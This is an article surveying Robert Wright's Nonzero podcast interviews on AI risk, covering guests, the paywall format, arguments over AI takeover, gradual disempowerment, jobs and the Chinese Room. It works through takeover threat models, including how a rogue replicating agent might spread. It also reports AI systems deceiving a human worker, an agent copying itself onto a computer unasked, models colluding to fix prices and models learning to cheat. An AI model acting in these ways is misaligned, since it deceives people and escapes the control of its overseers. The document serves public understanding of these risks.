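# Robert Wright's Interviews on AI Risk and AI Policy on the Nonzero Podcast

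## The podcast, its host and its AI guests

Robert Wright, born in 1957, is an American journalist and author who hosts *Nonzero*, a podcast of long conversations, most of them with a single guest. The show covers foreign policy, psychology, religion and science, and since 2023 it has increasingly covered artificial intelligence. Wright has interviewed researchers who study how AI could go wrong, campaigners who want to halt its development, skeptics who think the alarm is misplaced, and analysts of the rivalry between the United States and China. He is not a neutral host. On November 20, 2026, he used NonZero, the newsletter he publishes alongside the podcast, to call for a national AI pause.

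Guests on every side use the same few terms. *Artificial general intelligence*, or AGI, is AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. *Superintelligence* is AI far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Some people think AGI would lead to superintelligence very quickly. Wright's *Mutually Assured AI Malfunction* explains that a country that got there could then, in theory, dominate rivals only months behind. *Alignment* means making AI pursue the aims people intend. A *doomer* is someone who thinks AI is likely to destroy or permanently disempower humanity. Some guests accept that label and others reject it. Wright resists it, according to *Robert Wright sees an ‘earthquake’ coming from AI* (Lichtenberg, 2026), a profile for Fortune magazine.

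### Wright's career and ideas

Wright wrote about evolution before he turned to AI. *The Moral Animal* (1994) introduced general readers to evolutionary psychology, the study of how natural selection shaped the human mind. *Nonzero* (1999), which gave the podcast its name, argued that the chance of mutual gain has driven much of human history. *The Evolution of God* (2009) was a finalist for the Pulitzer Prize, and *Why Buddhism Is True* (2017) defended Buddhist ideas about suffering and perception on evolutionary grounds.

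In November 2005, Wright and the blogger Mickey Kaus launched Bloggingheads.tv, where pairs of journalists and academics argued by webcam. *The Intra-MAGA fight over AI* (Wright and Fenster, 2025) credits Greg Dingle with the technical side. Ezra Klein and Ta-Nehisi Coates were among the early participants. Wright announced in 2022 that the platform was winding down, but Bloggingheads.tv (2026) still lists his own episodes under the heading "Nonzero (The Wright Show)".

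Wright's acquaintance with AI goes back to 1983, when he interviewed Geoffrey Hinton, the computer scientist whose work on neural networks later became the basis of modern AI. In *The God We Deserve*, an interview with the podcaster Nathan Labenz for The Cognitive Revolution, Wright openly admitted how little he had made of it. In a 1984 article, he had assumed that engineers would have to understand the mind before they could write that understanding into machines. Hinton's approach succeeded without this step, because a network trained to predict words learned on its own how to represent their meaning. Wright realized this only in 2023, while under contract for a book on how people understand one another. According to Lichtenberg, Wright gave GPT-4 an elaborate story about a student and a professor and asked what the student would feel at the end, and the model answered with one word, "schadenfreude".

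*The God Test*, the book that grew out of this interest, went on sale on June 23, 2026, and Wright tries out parts of its argument on his guests. He argues that training a language model is at least as much like natural selection as like learning, since it compresses something comparable to millions of years of evolution into a few months. Customers then add another round of selection by choosing among the finished models. A customer may well want an agent that conceals a weak negotiating position or is good at sensing who holds power, so demand could favor deceptive, power-seeking systems even if alignment researchers would prefer otherwise.

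The argument then turns political. Wright believes that technology is joining humanity into a kind of global brain, an idea he takes from the Jesuit thinker Pierre Teilhard de Chardin. It remains open whether people will build worldwide coordination deliberately or whether a crisis or a seizure of power will impose it. The title alludes to the tests that gods are known for setting, which people pass by becoming, in some sense, better. Lawfare's *Latest in Podcasts and Multimedia* (2026) summarizes the remedy as new forms of international governance and a wider moral and cognitive perspective.

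Wright relies mainly on two ideas when he discusses policy. One is the *non-zero-sum* situation, in which both sides can gain or both can lose. Chess is zero-sum, because one player's win is the other's loss. Two farms that share a well are in a non-zero-sum situation, because both keep their water if they limit their pumping and both run dry if they pump as fast as they can.

*Cognitive empathy* means understanding how a situation looks to someone else, without necessarily sharing their feelings or approving of their aims. Wright gives the example of American limits on the sale of advanced chips to China, which he suspects China finds more threatening than American policymakers realize. A person can believe this without taking China's side. In 80,000 Hours' *Robert Wright on using cognitive empathy to save the world*, he complained that anyone who tries to see how the governments of Russia,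 China, Iran or North Korea view things gets called an apologist.

Wright needs both ideas because rivals who misread each other will miss deals that would benefit both. He sees the AI race as the most dangerous case of this.

### The format and the paywall

In *Robert Wright's Nonzero*, Wright describes his guests as people with nothing in common except that he is curious about what they think. Episodes usually have a free part of about an hour, followed by *Overtime*, which is open only to paying subscribers. In the AI interviews, the free part has run from about 47 to 78 minutes. Overtime can be longer than the free part. When Liron Shapira, host of the podcast *Doom Debates*, appeared in *The Allure and Danger of Agentic AI* (2026), the free part ended after 54 minutes and the last Overtime chapter began at an hour and nine minutes.

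Each episode page gives the guest's affiliation, usually a recording date, and a list of chapter titles with times. The list is a decent index to the free part, since anyone can go to the minute and listen. For Overtime, non-subscribers often have only the titles, which are poor evidence of an argument. One chapter of *AI and Existential Risk* (2023), with the safety entrepreneur Connor Leahy, is called "Connor: Don't put your trust in AI companies", which gives his position but not his reasons. A chapter of *Two Visions of AI Apocalypse* (2025), with the machine-learning researcher David Krueger, is called "Will advanced AIs be insatiable?", which doesn't indicate Krueger's answer.

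Because of the paywall, people who listen only to the free parts also probably hear more of the set-up than of the dispute. Wright and Shapira got to what the page calls the "(double) crux" of their disagreement only in Overtime. The paid part of *The AI Safety Vibe Shift* (2026) contains Krueger's account of what "solving" alignment would mean, and the paid part of *How to Not Lose Control of AI* (2025), with the physicist Max Tegmark, includes a chapter on alignment's "inherent shortcomings".

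There are exceptions. The conversation with the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, *Does AI Understand Things?* (2024), is public. *The Ideology Behind AI* (2026), in which Leahy returned, runs for 87 minutes with no Overtime listed. On November 5, 2026, Wright released the 73-minute Overtime of his debate about China with Jeremie Harris, a co-founder of Gladstone AI. Guests sometimes republish an interview. 80,000 Hours, for example, cross-posted one from January 2024 as *Robert Wright & Rob Wiblin on the truth about Effective Altruism*. Transcripts are useful where available, though The Cognitive Revolution warns that its automatic ones can contain wrong words or name the wrong speaker.

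Release dates can also mislead, because an episode can come out weeks after it was recorded. Wright recorded *Is AI Evolving into an Existential Threat?* (2023) with Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, on October 10. He later added a preamble about the upheaval at OpenAI, which began in mid-November, so Hendrycks could not have been responding to it in the interview.

### How AI came to fill the show

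Wright's first notable AI guest was Eliezer Yudkowsky, whom he talked with in 2010, long before AI was a fashionable subject. Yudkowsky has since become the best-known proponent of the view that superintelligence would probably kill everyone. He had begun as an enthusiast for the "singularity", a point at which machine intelligence starts to improve too fast for people to follow. Wright remembers him as still in transition at the time of the interview, already more a doomer than not but without the distress he later showed.

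Wright reissued the conversation to paying subscribers on April 28, 2023 as *AI, Evolution, and the Singularity*, and it came up in the Overtime of *Rationalism and AI Doomerism* (2025), with Shapira. In their own Overtimes in autumn 2026, Leahy discussed how Yudkowsky became a doomer, and the journalist Garrison Lovely discussed doubts about Yudkowsky's candor.

Wright says he did not follow AI closely between 2010 and the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The reissue marks his return to the subject, and new interviews followed within weeks. Podm8, a podcast directory, lists eight episodes released between May 6 and May 31, 2023. Two were about AI. In one, Wright and the technology journalist Timothy B. Lee discussed whether anxiety about AI was overblown. The other was *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023), with the policy analyst Samuel Hammond. The rest dealt mostly with American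 politics and foreign affairs.

Wright's interest in evolution shaped these early conversations. He discussed natural selection with Hammond and "Darwinian dynamics" with Hendrycks. In *In Defense of AI Doomerism* (2024), he and Shapira discussed whether evolution explains the will to power and whether an AI would have one. His other preoccupation came up with Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which studies dangerous AI capabilities, in the Overtime of *Brave New AI World* (2024), which has a chapter on "China-phobia and non-zero-sum dynamics".

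The interviews became more frequent in March 2025, when Hendrycks returned to discuss a paper on how fear of sabotage might restrain the AI race between the United States and China. Wright does not usually send podcast episodes to his newsletter's readers, but he sent this one because he thought it particularly important. In April he recorded *The case for alarm about artificial intelligence* (2025) with Holly Elmore, who leads the protest group PauseAI US, and spoke to Tegmark the next day. Three weeks later he recorded *OpenAI and the AI Arms Race* (2025) with Steven Adler, who had left OpenAI.

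Current events determined much of what Wright discussed in 2026. In April the topic was Mythos, an Anthropic model with formidable hacking skills. In August it was an OpenAI model's "breakout", which Wright covered briefly with Hammond and at greater length with Krueger. His interviews with Shapira became a recurring review of the week's AI news. Seven of the nine recordings the newsletter released between November 3 and November 24, 2026, dealt wholly or partly with AI, including one with the mathematician Steven Strogatz on AI's effect on mathematics.

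### The guests

The table lists the main AI guests up to the start of December 2026. Dates are recording dates unless marked "out", which means the date of release or posting. The dates come from the newsletter's episode pages and Bloggingheads.tv, which gives no exact date for several autumn 2026 episodes.

| Guest | Role | Date | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety researchers and former lab staff* | | | |
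| Dan Hendrycks | Center for AI Safety | Oct 10, 2023; out Mar 5, 2025 | Evolutionary pressures on AI; deterrence between the US and China |
| Nathan Labenz | Podcaster; early tester of GPT-4 | Mar 2024; out Nov 27, 2024 | Open-source AI; the ideology of Anthropic's chief executive |
| Jeffrey Ladish | Palisade Research | June 19, 2024 | Hacking, bioweapons and other dangers |
| Steven Adler | Formerly OpenAI | May 21, 2025 | OpenAI from the inside; the arms race |
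| David Krueger | University of Montréal | Sept 24, 2025; Aug 13, 2026 | Sudden and gradual loss of control; the OpenAI breakout |
| Cameron Berg | AI researcher | Out Jan 8, 2026 | Whether AIs are sentient |
| Scott Aaronson | Quantum computing expert; former alignment researcher | Out Nov 3, 2026 | AI and quantum physics; a slowdown |
| *Campaigners* | | | |
| Connor Leahy | Conjecture, later ControlAI | July 11, 2023; July 17, 2026; autumn 2026 | Existential risk; beliefs of AI leaders; regulation |
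| Liron Shapira | Pause AI; *Doom Debates* | May 6, 2024; Oct 15, 2025; Mar 10, 2026; three or more in autumn 2026 | The case for doom; AI agents; weekly news |
| Holly Elmore | PauseAI US | Apr 29, 2025; out Feb 2026 | Why to pause; shaming those who fuel the race |
| Max Tegmark | MIT; Future of Life Institute | Apr 30, 2025 | Keeping control of AI |
| Andrea Miotti | ControlAI | Mar 17, 2026 | Preventing superintelligence |
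| Tyler Johnston | Midas Project | Out by June 16, 2026 | The AI industry's lobbying |
| *Skeptics* | | | |
| Timothy B. Lee | *Understanding AI* newsletter | Out May 16, 2023; out Feb 10, 2026; spring 2026 | AI anxiety; whether progress is speeding up |
| Gary Marcus | Cognitive scientist | Feb 13, 2024 | Whether AI understands |
| Emily Bender and Alex Hanna | Authors of *The AI Con* | Out Jan 27, 2026 | Whether language models are more than "stochastic parrots" |
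| Sayash Kapoor | Co-author of "AI as Normal Technology" | Out Nov 24, 2026 | What would make a technology abnormal |
| *Policy and China analysts* | | | |
| Samuel Hammond | Foundation for American Innovation | May 30, 2023; Aug 3, 2026 | A state-backed AI safety project, proposed and revisited |
| Zhengyu Huang | Author of *Rethinking China* | Spring 2026 | American narratives about China |
| Tianyu Fang | Technology writer | Spring 2026 | How China sees AI and the chip war |
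| Lennart Heim | Technology analyst | Apr 29, 2026 | Mythos and US–China relations |
| Ryan Fedasiuk | American Enterprise Institute | June 8, 2026 | The AI race; global governance |
| Jeremie Harris | Gladstone AI | Autumn 2026 | A pause; how to deal with China |

Shapira has appeared most often, at least six times, and Leahy and Lee have each appeared three times. These repeat visits let listeners compare interviews with the same guest over time. Hammond, for instance, returned in *Fasten Your Bot-belts* (2026) to revisit the proposal he had made three years earlier, and Leahy moved in the meantime from running a company to lobbying for regulation.

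Safety researchers and campaigners account for 24 of the appearances in the table and skeptics for six, so a regular listener hears the case for worrying about AI about four times as often as the case against it. Wright does argue with worried guests, sometimes at length, but most of the people he argues with share his sense that something very large is under way.

Defenders of the industry are even rarer. None of the guests in the table appeared as an employee of OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The closest Wright has come is probably Reid Hoffman, the technology investor and co-founder of LinkedIn. Bloggingheads.tv (2024) posted his episode on January 16 of that year. A few months later, Wright (2024) asked Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of Wired magazine, why he calls himself a techno-optimist.

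The podcast also has few guests from inside China, which is odd because Wright wants Americans to understand how the Chinese government sees things. One exception was an anonymous AI journalist who joined him and Shapira from Beijing for part of the November 13, 2026 episode.

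## Whether AI will escape human control

Wright has argued about this question most persistently with Liron Shapira, in three of their conversations from May 2024, October 2025 and March 2026. Shapira thinks of himself as a more accessible version of Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the first interview, whose transcript Shapira (2025) published as *Why I'm Scared GPT-9 Will Murder Me*, he put the chance of doom by 2040 at 50%, defining doom as the loss of more than 99% of the future's potential value. His estimate was still 50% in mid-2026.

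Shapira supported the number partly by pointing to people who had left OpenAI. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the standard method for training chatbots to behave as intended, had said 50%, and Daniel Kokotajlo had said 70%. Wright, briefly playing the role of OpenAI's publicist, replied that people who put the odds that high would be unhappy at any AI company. Shapira agreed that safety work attracts worriers, but thought it mattered that these were the company's own experts.

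Wright was more interested in how AI might escape human control than in how likely that was. He complained that doomers jump straight to a world that machines already run, and he wanted someone to describe how we would get there, in a novel if necessary.

### The case for a takeover

In a March 2026 interview, transcribed as *I'm Watching AI Take Everyone's Job*, Shapira reduced the case to two questions: can an AI defeat humanity, and if it can, will it? He treated the first as easy to answer. He said a superintelligence would be like a billion minds, each smarter than Einstein, spread over many data centers, and people would have no better chance against it than the ancient Greeks would against a modern army. He did not think any system had reached that point, and he said people could still switch off an agent that tried its hardest to go rogue.

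How quickly that could change depends partly on hardware. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested that the time it takes to build data centers would keep AI from outpacing everyone. Shapira answered that the human brain is smaller than a basketball and runs on about 12 watts, so a better algorithm might produce superintelligence on existing chips. The brain does show that efficient intelligence is physically possible, but not that anyone is about to find the algorithm, let alone that the change would come overnight.

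For the second question, Shapira relies on *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals all have reason to seek power and resources. He gave the example that someone who watched him drive all over town might conclude that he loves driving, when he actually uses the car to get whatever he wants that day, such as chocolate. Money, influence and control over one's surroundings are also useful for many goals. An AI whose only goal was to build a nice water park would finish it sooner with more of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer is an extreme case, in which an AI whose sole aim is to make paperclips turns the whole planet, including people, into raw material.

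These concerns would matter much less if developers could choose an AI's goals precisely. Yudkowsky uses an analogy with natural selection to argue that they can't. Selection favors whatever spreads genes, so in a loose sense spreading genes is its "goal". Yet it produced humans, who mostly don't pursue that goal. Humans have appetites that used to lead to offspring, such as a taste for sugar and a desire for sex, and once they were clever enough they invented diet soda and contraception. Training might do something similar to AI. Developers reward the behavior they want and get a system whose drives happened to produce that behavior during training. When the system becomes capable enough to have new options, those drives can lead it to act in ways the developers didn't intend.

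*Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025), an interview with Yudkowsky's co-author Nate Soares, describes AI systems as "grown" rather than "crafted". Such systems may end up with almost any drives, and power is useful for pursuing almost any drive, so an AI could seek power even if nobody designed it to. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) reports that Yudkowsky and Soares regard loss of control as the default outcome for this reason.

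In 2024 Shapira used evolution differently. He asked Wright to imagine standing on the lifeless Earth four billion years ago and predicting tiny machines that would never stop copying themselves. The prediction would have sounded like science fiction, but that is where the process led. A breeder can produce a dog with little interest in sex, but if the breeding stops, the interest will return within a few generations. Shapira thinks "hardcore" AI is a similarly stable outcome, because an AI that isn't relentless will lose its resources to one that is.

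These two uses of evolution are in tension. Yudkowsky says selection produced creatures that don't pursue what they were selected for, while Shapira says it reliably produces creatures that do. They can both be right if the timescales differ, but then Shapira's selection pressure works only after many rounds of competition among AIs, which tells us little about the first superintelligence. Shapira answers that a superintelligence would foresee the competition and make itself relentless in advance. But that assumes it already cares a good deal about winning, which is what Wright was asking him to explain.

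### Does intelligence want power?

Wright accepted that a clever AI might grab resources in pursuit of a goal, but he didn't see why it would keep going once it reached the goal. In his view, even a monstrous AI asked for a billion paperclips should stop at a billion. He thought Elon Musk conquers one industry and then looks for the next because he is human, and natural selection produced people who are never satisfied.

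Shapira replied that important tasks rarely have an end. A missile-defense AI could in principle sit idle when no missiles are coming, but if every country has one, each must keep anticipating the others. One of these AIs might report a 42% chance of destruction within five years and recommend that its owners leave it on. Wright was fine with this as long as the AI was only recommending it. Shapira also replied that nobody knows how to build an AI that reliably stops when told to, a property researchers call *corrigibility*.

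Bostrom gave what may be a better answer in *Superintelligence* (2014). An AI that wants to be as sure as possible of having made a billion paperclips can always count them again, and more resources would let it count more carefully. This argument applies only if the AI is a maximizer, meaning that it keeps trying to raise the probability of success however small the gain. An AI that only needed to be probably finished would stop. The argument therefore depends heavily on whether training produces maximizers, and instrumental convergence can't settle that.

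Wright also asked for an example from ordinary life. Shapira imagined an entrepreneur who asks a chatbot to boost a skateboard business and gets back a program that turns out to be a new agent, which uses other people's computers without permission and manipulates people into working for free. Wright asked what would happen if the owner ruled out anything illegal. Shapira replied that plenty of harm is legal, since a business can shorten lives through pollution without breaking a law. Wright could imagine this getting out of hand, especially in an arms race. But he said he was "still not there yet" on the idea of a new life-form with a will to power. To him it still looked like an accident that people would notice and clamp down on.

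He had some evidence, because chatbots do try to follow instructions. Shapira attributed this to feedback from human raters, who reward polite and harmless answers in conversation. Nobody, Shapira said, had given comparable feedback on what happens after an AI gives someone a program and the program starts acting in the world. That was a fair point about training in 2024, but it shows only that good behavior might not carry over.

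They also disagreed about a test in which GPT-4 had deceived a human worker. Wright wondered whether the model was just imitating the many deceivers in its training text. Shapira worried less about imitation than about a model concluding through reasoning that deception works, because smarter models would do so more often. Wright's suspicion weakens his own objection that AI has no will to power because it lacks our evolutionary history. An AI may still learn one from billions of pages by people who have that history. Wright came close to saying this later in the interview, when he remarked that human values are the last thing anyone should want an AI to share.

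The dispute continued in Wright's October 2025 interview with Shapira. Wright spent about 18 of the 47 free minutes on two chapters, one titled "Does intelligence want power?" and the other about Yudkowsky's Darwinian metaphor. The chapter titles don't show how Shapira answered.

### One rare variant among many agents

In March 2026 Wright described his own account of how AI could escape control, which he finds more plausible than the idea that any superintelligence would take over. In his scenario, a vast number of AI agents operate with little supervision, and hardly any of them have an urge to take over. But if one does and it is replicating, it may end up in control. Wright compared this to evolution. Each mutation that led to humans was unlikely, he said, but evolution is so good at keeping useful mutations that intelligent animals were probably going to appear anyway.

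Shapira went straight to his "can it, will it" scheme without addressing this argument, so it was never properly tested on the show.

The argument is right that even a rare tendency to go rogue will probably appear if enough agents are running. Suppose one agent in a million has the tendency, independently of the others, and ten million agents are running. About ten will have it, and the chance that none does is roughly 1 in 22,000. But it is much harder for a rogue agent to spread than to appear. Suppose each rogue agent makes an average of 0.8 working copies before someone shuts it down. A single rogue then leads to about five agents in all, counting itself, and the line dies out. If the average is 1.2 instead, the expected number grows by a fifth every generation and passes a million after about 76 generations. Whether the average is above or below one therefore matters far more than how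 rare the first rogue was.

Wright recounted from memory a story about an AI agent copying itself. The creator of OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent, was traveling when he reportedly found that the agent had put a working version of itself on his home computer without being asked. Wright pointed out that the agent could not have copied the language model it ran on, which stayed with the company that owned it. The agent didn't need to copy the model because it could use it from anywhere, but this dependence is also a weakness because the company can cut off access. A rogue agent running on a model that anyone can download would be harder to stop.

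The copies must also inherit the tendency. Organisms inherit traits through genes, but agents that run on the same model differ mainly in their instructions, their stored memories and their "skills", which are plain text files of step-by-step directions. Shapira said that agents now write many of these files themselves, so the files can vary and be passed on. It is less clear whether a lasting tendency to seek power could survive in a text file. If the tendency is in the underlying model instead, every agent using that model has it, not just one rare mutant. Testers would then be more likely to catch it, but the consequences of missing it would be much worse.

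Finally, seeking power has to be advantageous, even with people trying to stamp it out. Wright's material is strongest on this point, because he thinks people will often encourage the wrong traits. In 2024 he compared AI to a chief executive hired for the ability to find new ways to reach a company's goals. In June 2026, on Shapira's show, he cited an experiment in which two language models each ran a company, with instructions to maximize profit, and ended up fixing prices when they could talk to each other. Nathan Labenz, interviewing Wright for The Cognitive Revolution, added that a model rewarded for cheating in one setting can learn to cheat generally.

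This suggests that the first power-seeker might not be so rare. It doesn't show that power-seekers would multiply faster than people could remove them, and Wright has no estimate of that. Still, his scenario assumes much less than Shapira's, because no agent has to be smarter than humanity and most agents can be harmless. People would also be more likely to get a warning, since they would probably see several small outbreaks before a large one.

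### Losing control by degrees

David Krueger's alternative is *gradual disempowerment*, which doesn't require a rogue agent. People lose control step by step as AI takes over economic, political and cultural roles. In the September 2025 interview, Wright discussed Yudkowsky and Soares's picture of takeover with him before turning to this scenario. Krueger had written a paper on it with several colleagues, including David Duvenaud, a computer scientist who had worked on safety at Anthropic. Wright later called it the boiling-frog version.

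People would lose control mostly because governments and companies would no longer depend on them. These institutions have had to pay some attention to ordinary people because they need them as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does the work better and more cheaply, each employer, ministry and army has a good reason to use it. People then gradually lose their bargaining power without anyone deciding to hand over control. Duvenaud compares their position with that of the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land and had the connections, but when a huge new source of wealth appeared, most of it went to other people.

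Unlike a sudden takeover, gradual disempowerment has no attacker and no moment when people could, at least in theory, resist. Better alignment in the narrow sense wouldn't prevent it, because an AI that does exactly what its company wants can still make the company's workers unnecessary. The comparison with aristocrats also suggests that losing control doesn't have to mean extinction, since many aristocrats lost their power and stayed comfortable. Whether people could do as well would depend on whether they kept enough ownership and political rights to claim a share. Krueger and Wright spent about eight minutes on whether humans can, or should, stay "in the loop".

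Max Tegmark's 2025 interview is harder to classify. The chapter titles that Wright published describe AI as a species rather than a technology and call loss of control the biggest risk. One species can displace another quickly or over centuries, so Tegmark's phrase doesn't specify how fast this would happen. The Overtime included a chapter on AI autonomy. Only the titles are public for Connor Leahy's July 2023 interview, too. Wright asked him what an aligned AI would look like, and they discussed why it matters to see what is going on inside a model. Those questions matter for every route to losing control, because people can hardly correct a system whose aims they can't read.

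### Jobs, and the trouble with AI being useful

Gradual disempowerment would presumably start at work, and in March 2026 Wright and Shapira spent much of the hour on employment. Shapira had mostly stopped writing code and was instead managing four AI agents, which he said was like having a million dollars a year to spend on engineers. Designing thumbnails for his videos used to take about five hours of people's time. Now an AI made twenty and a person spent a minute choosing. He guessed that the net effect on most people's jobs would be bad, though he wasn't very confident.

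Wright doubted the usual reassurance that new technology creates at least as many jobs as it destroys. Even if it does, he said, the new jobs take time to appear, and AI is moving fast. A newsletter could use AI to expand rather than to replace its interns, but readers' attention is finite, so it would take readers from another publication that employs people. In response to the idea that customers will pay for a human touch, Wright said he did not care whether his accountant was human. He wanted optimists to name the desk work that people would still do better than AI in five years. Shapira objected to the common claim that people will lose their jobs to a person using AI rather than to AI itself, because AI can also use AI.

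Wright's point about attention works well for media but is weaker elsewhere, because demand for medicine or housing has no similar ceiling. His challenge also doesn't address a standard reply from economics, that people can keep working at things AI does better as long as computing power is scarce and more valuable in other uses. That reply gets weaker as computing gets cheaper, and it doesn't imply that wages will be good.

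Wright's five-year challenge dates from March 2026, so it stays open until 2031. Shapira has already made one wrong forecast about jobs. Show notes he posted for another podcast appearance mention his "failed unemployment forecast".

Shapira also conceded that AI is "very net positive right now", which campaigners usually avoid admitting. Critics ask doomers what stopping in 2023 would have achieved, apart from depriving everyone of useful tools, and he accepts that the gamble of continuing has gone well so far. He compared humanity to Icarus, enjoying the view and tempted to fly higher. He doesn't claim to extrapolate from the present to doom, because he expects the future to be different in kind.

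This is candid, and it makes his forecast hard to test. If good years don't count against the forecast, we can't treat bad years as support for it, so it rests entirely on the argument about superintelligence. Krueger's scenario is different because people lose control through AI's benefits. Wright made that connection when he said that AI's appeal to individuals is "part of the dynamic by which it takes over the world".

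### How Wright changed his mind

When Wright interviewed Yudkowsky in 2010, he found him annoying and thought he could answer the worry about AI by asking why a machine would seek power if natural selection had not given it the urge. He told Shapira this story in the interview *Robert Wright's New Book, The God Test, Launches Today*. Shapira reminded him that Geoffrey Hinton's public alarm in 2023 had helped make him reconsider, and Wright agreed that until then he had not taken human extinction by AI seriously at all.

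The 2024 interview shows that Wright didn't give up his skepticism of AI doom all at once. He changed his mind because he went through Yudkowsky's arguments for the book and failed to "kill these dead". He also saw growing evidence of AIs behaving as the theory predicted, and strong commercial reasons for giving them autonomy. On June 29, 2026, he recorded *Is AI Humanity's Last Exam?* (2026) with two staff members of *The American Conservative*. An early chapter of the episode is titled "Why Bob stopped being an AI doom skeptic".

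Wright mainly changed his mind about who had the burden of proof. In 2010 he thought Yudkowsky had to show why AI would want power. By 2026 he thought skeptics had to show that it wouldn't, and that none had managed to. An argument that no one has refuted can still be wrong, and Wright's estimate of the risk is consistent with that. He put the chance of total human extinction within a century at "closer to 5% than 0". Shapira's figure for doom by 2040 was about ten times as high, though the two were measuring different things. Shapira called Wright's estimate low and said he would give nuclear war alone more than 5%. Wright replied that a war that left even a few survivors would not count as extinction.

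He is much gloomier about everything short of that. He thinks it more likely than not that things will get really bad within the next few decades, and "disturbingly likely" that life will be dystopian within about eight years. He expects AI to disrupt work, education, family life and mental health all at once, and fears that frightened people will turn to an authoritarian leader, as Germans did between the wars. That leader could then use AI for surveillance and persuasion. These reasons have little to do with machines seeking power, and on this view most people could lose control even if AI did exactly what its owners told it to.

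## Skeptics on understanding and hype

Shapira and Krueger both assume that AI is already very capable or soon will be. Wright's skeptical guests question this in different ways. Gary Marcus mainly doubts that language models understand what they write. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna share that doubt and also think the models are far less useful than their makers claim. Sayash Kapoor puts AI in the same class as electricity but expects it to change society slowly. These are separate questions, because a machine can be useful without understanding anything, and useful machines have often taken decades to spread.

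### Gary Marcus and the Chinese Room

Marcus, a cognitive scientist, has long argued that neural networks need to be combined with explicit rules and symbols. He and Wright talked on February 13, 2024. The chapter list of Wright's *Does AI Understand Things?* shows about ten minutes of the hour on Wright's claim that the Chinese Room argument is dead.

The philosopher John Searle published that argument in 1980. He imagined himself in a room, unable to read Chinese. Someone passes him questions written in Chinese, though he doesn't know they are questions, and a rulebook tells him which shapes to send back. The rules are so good that the Chinese speakers outside think he understands the language. He doesn't, and he sees nothing else in the room that does. Searle argued that a computer is in the same position, since it also follows rules to turn symbols into other symbols. A program could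 therefore hold a perfect conversation without understanding any of it. In his terms, it has *syntax*, or rules for handling symbols, but no *semantics*, the link between symbols and what they mean.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* notes that the argument has drawn many critical replies. According to the best known, the "systems reply", the man is just one part of the system, and the whole room understands Chinese. Searle answered that he could memorize the rulebook, do all the work in his head and still not know Chinese.

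Wright published his own reply that February in a NonZero Newsletter essay, *Yes, AIs 'understand' things*. He thinks that Searle was arguably right about the AI of 1980 but that language models do have semantics. A model represents each word as a long list of numbers, called a *vector*, which works like a position on a map. Wright illustrates this with animals, scored for how lethal and fast they are. The last column below is an addition to his example.

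| Animal | Lethality | Speed | Backbone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rattlesnake | 8 | 3 | 10 |
| Scorpion | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Tiger | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Measured only by lethality and speed, the rattlesnake is √(3² + 1²), or about 3.2, from the scorpion and √(2² + 7²), or about 7.3, from the tiger, so the scorpion is closer. Adding the backbone column raises the distance to the scorpion to √(3² + 1² + 10²), or about 10.5, but doesn't change the distance to the tiger, so the tiger is now closer. Each new dimension lets the map capture another way in which things are alike or different.

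A real model has thousands of dimensions, few of them as tidy as these, and nobody fills in the scores. The model starts with meaningless numbers, predicts text, and adjusts the numbers after each error. "Shoe" ends up closer to "boot" than to "tree" because that helps with prediction. Wright compares the result to what a person knows about tigers, which is also largely a collection of properties. He adds that researchers have begun to find individual concepts inside models and alter them. This is better evidence than the map alone because it suggests that the model uses these representations. In the Lawfare interview (Rozenshtein and Wright, 2026, *Scaling Laws*), he also pointed out that networks trained on images develop filters that detect edges, much as the brain has neurons that do, though nobody programmed the networks to do this.

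Searle could object that such a map relates words only to other words. It may place "apple" near "banana", but nothing connects "apple" to an actual apple. Wright answers that many models can now take in images, so someone can point a phone at an apple, ask what it is, and get the right answer.

But Searle dealt with cameras in the 1980 paper. If a camera sends its pictures into the room as more symbols, the man shuffles those too and learns nothing about apples. The argument doesn't depend on a crude rulebook either. With enough time, the man could do a language model's arithmetic by hand, including the vector operations, and he still wouldn't understand Chinese. So Wright hasn't refuted the argument, but he has made the systems reply much stronger, because he can point to something in the room besides the man that relates the symbols to meanings.

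Whether that amounts to understanding depends on the definition. Wright wants one that leaves consciousness out, since nobody can tell whether an AI has experiences. He proposes that a system understands if it processes information in a way that is functionally comparable to what the brain does when people understand. Ted Farris, commenting on a later episode of Wright's podcast, objected that on this view a car "understands" that its driver isn't wearing a seatbelt. Wright's definition is stricter than that, because a seatbelt sensor has little in common with a brain. But the definition is hard to apply because, as Wright admits, much about both brains and models is still unknown.

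### What Marcus said in reply

Marcus and Wright spent about fifteen more minutes discussing whether the "semantic space" deserves its name and whether it corresponds to the real world. Much of the written record of Marcus's side comes from listeners who argued with Wright in the comments on the episode page (Wright, 2024). By their account, Marcus compared language models to autocomplete and thought that GPT-4's "schadenfreude" answer, which had impressed Wright, could be just another statistical correlation.

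Wright complained that his critics kept talking about statistical patterns and ignored the structures that models develop to handle them. One critic replied that the structures are nothing more than those patterns. The structures do come from the patterns, but they could still represent the world, just as a surveyor's map represents the land even though it consists entirely of measurements.

The listeners also relayed several of Marcus's examples. GPT-4 could name Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but in a separate conversation couldn't name Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son. A Tesla had driven into a jet, presumably because its training hadn't prepared it for one. Asked for a picture of a room with no elephants in it, an AI drew elephants. These failures were real, but they involved systems from early 2024, and even then some showed less than they seemed to. As one listener noted, the elephants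 were the fault of the image generator, and the language model could easily write a limerick without any. People, like GPT-4, also recall facts more easily in one direction than the other.

Marcus's larger complaint was about research strategy. He told Wright that he had never seen a field so intellectually narrow, with about 95% of researchers working on the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots. He predicted that by 2030 people would wish they had tried other things sooner. 2030 is still some way off, and so far the field's narrowness has not stopped it from producing results that few people expected in 2024.

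### Stochastic parrots

Wright recorded his debate with Bender and Hanna on January 20, 2026. Bender is a linguist at the University of Washington, and Hanna works at the Distributed AI Research Institute. They had published *The AI Con* the year before.

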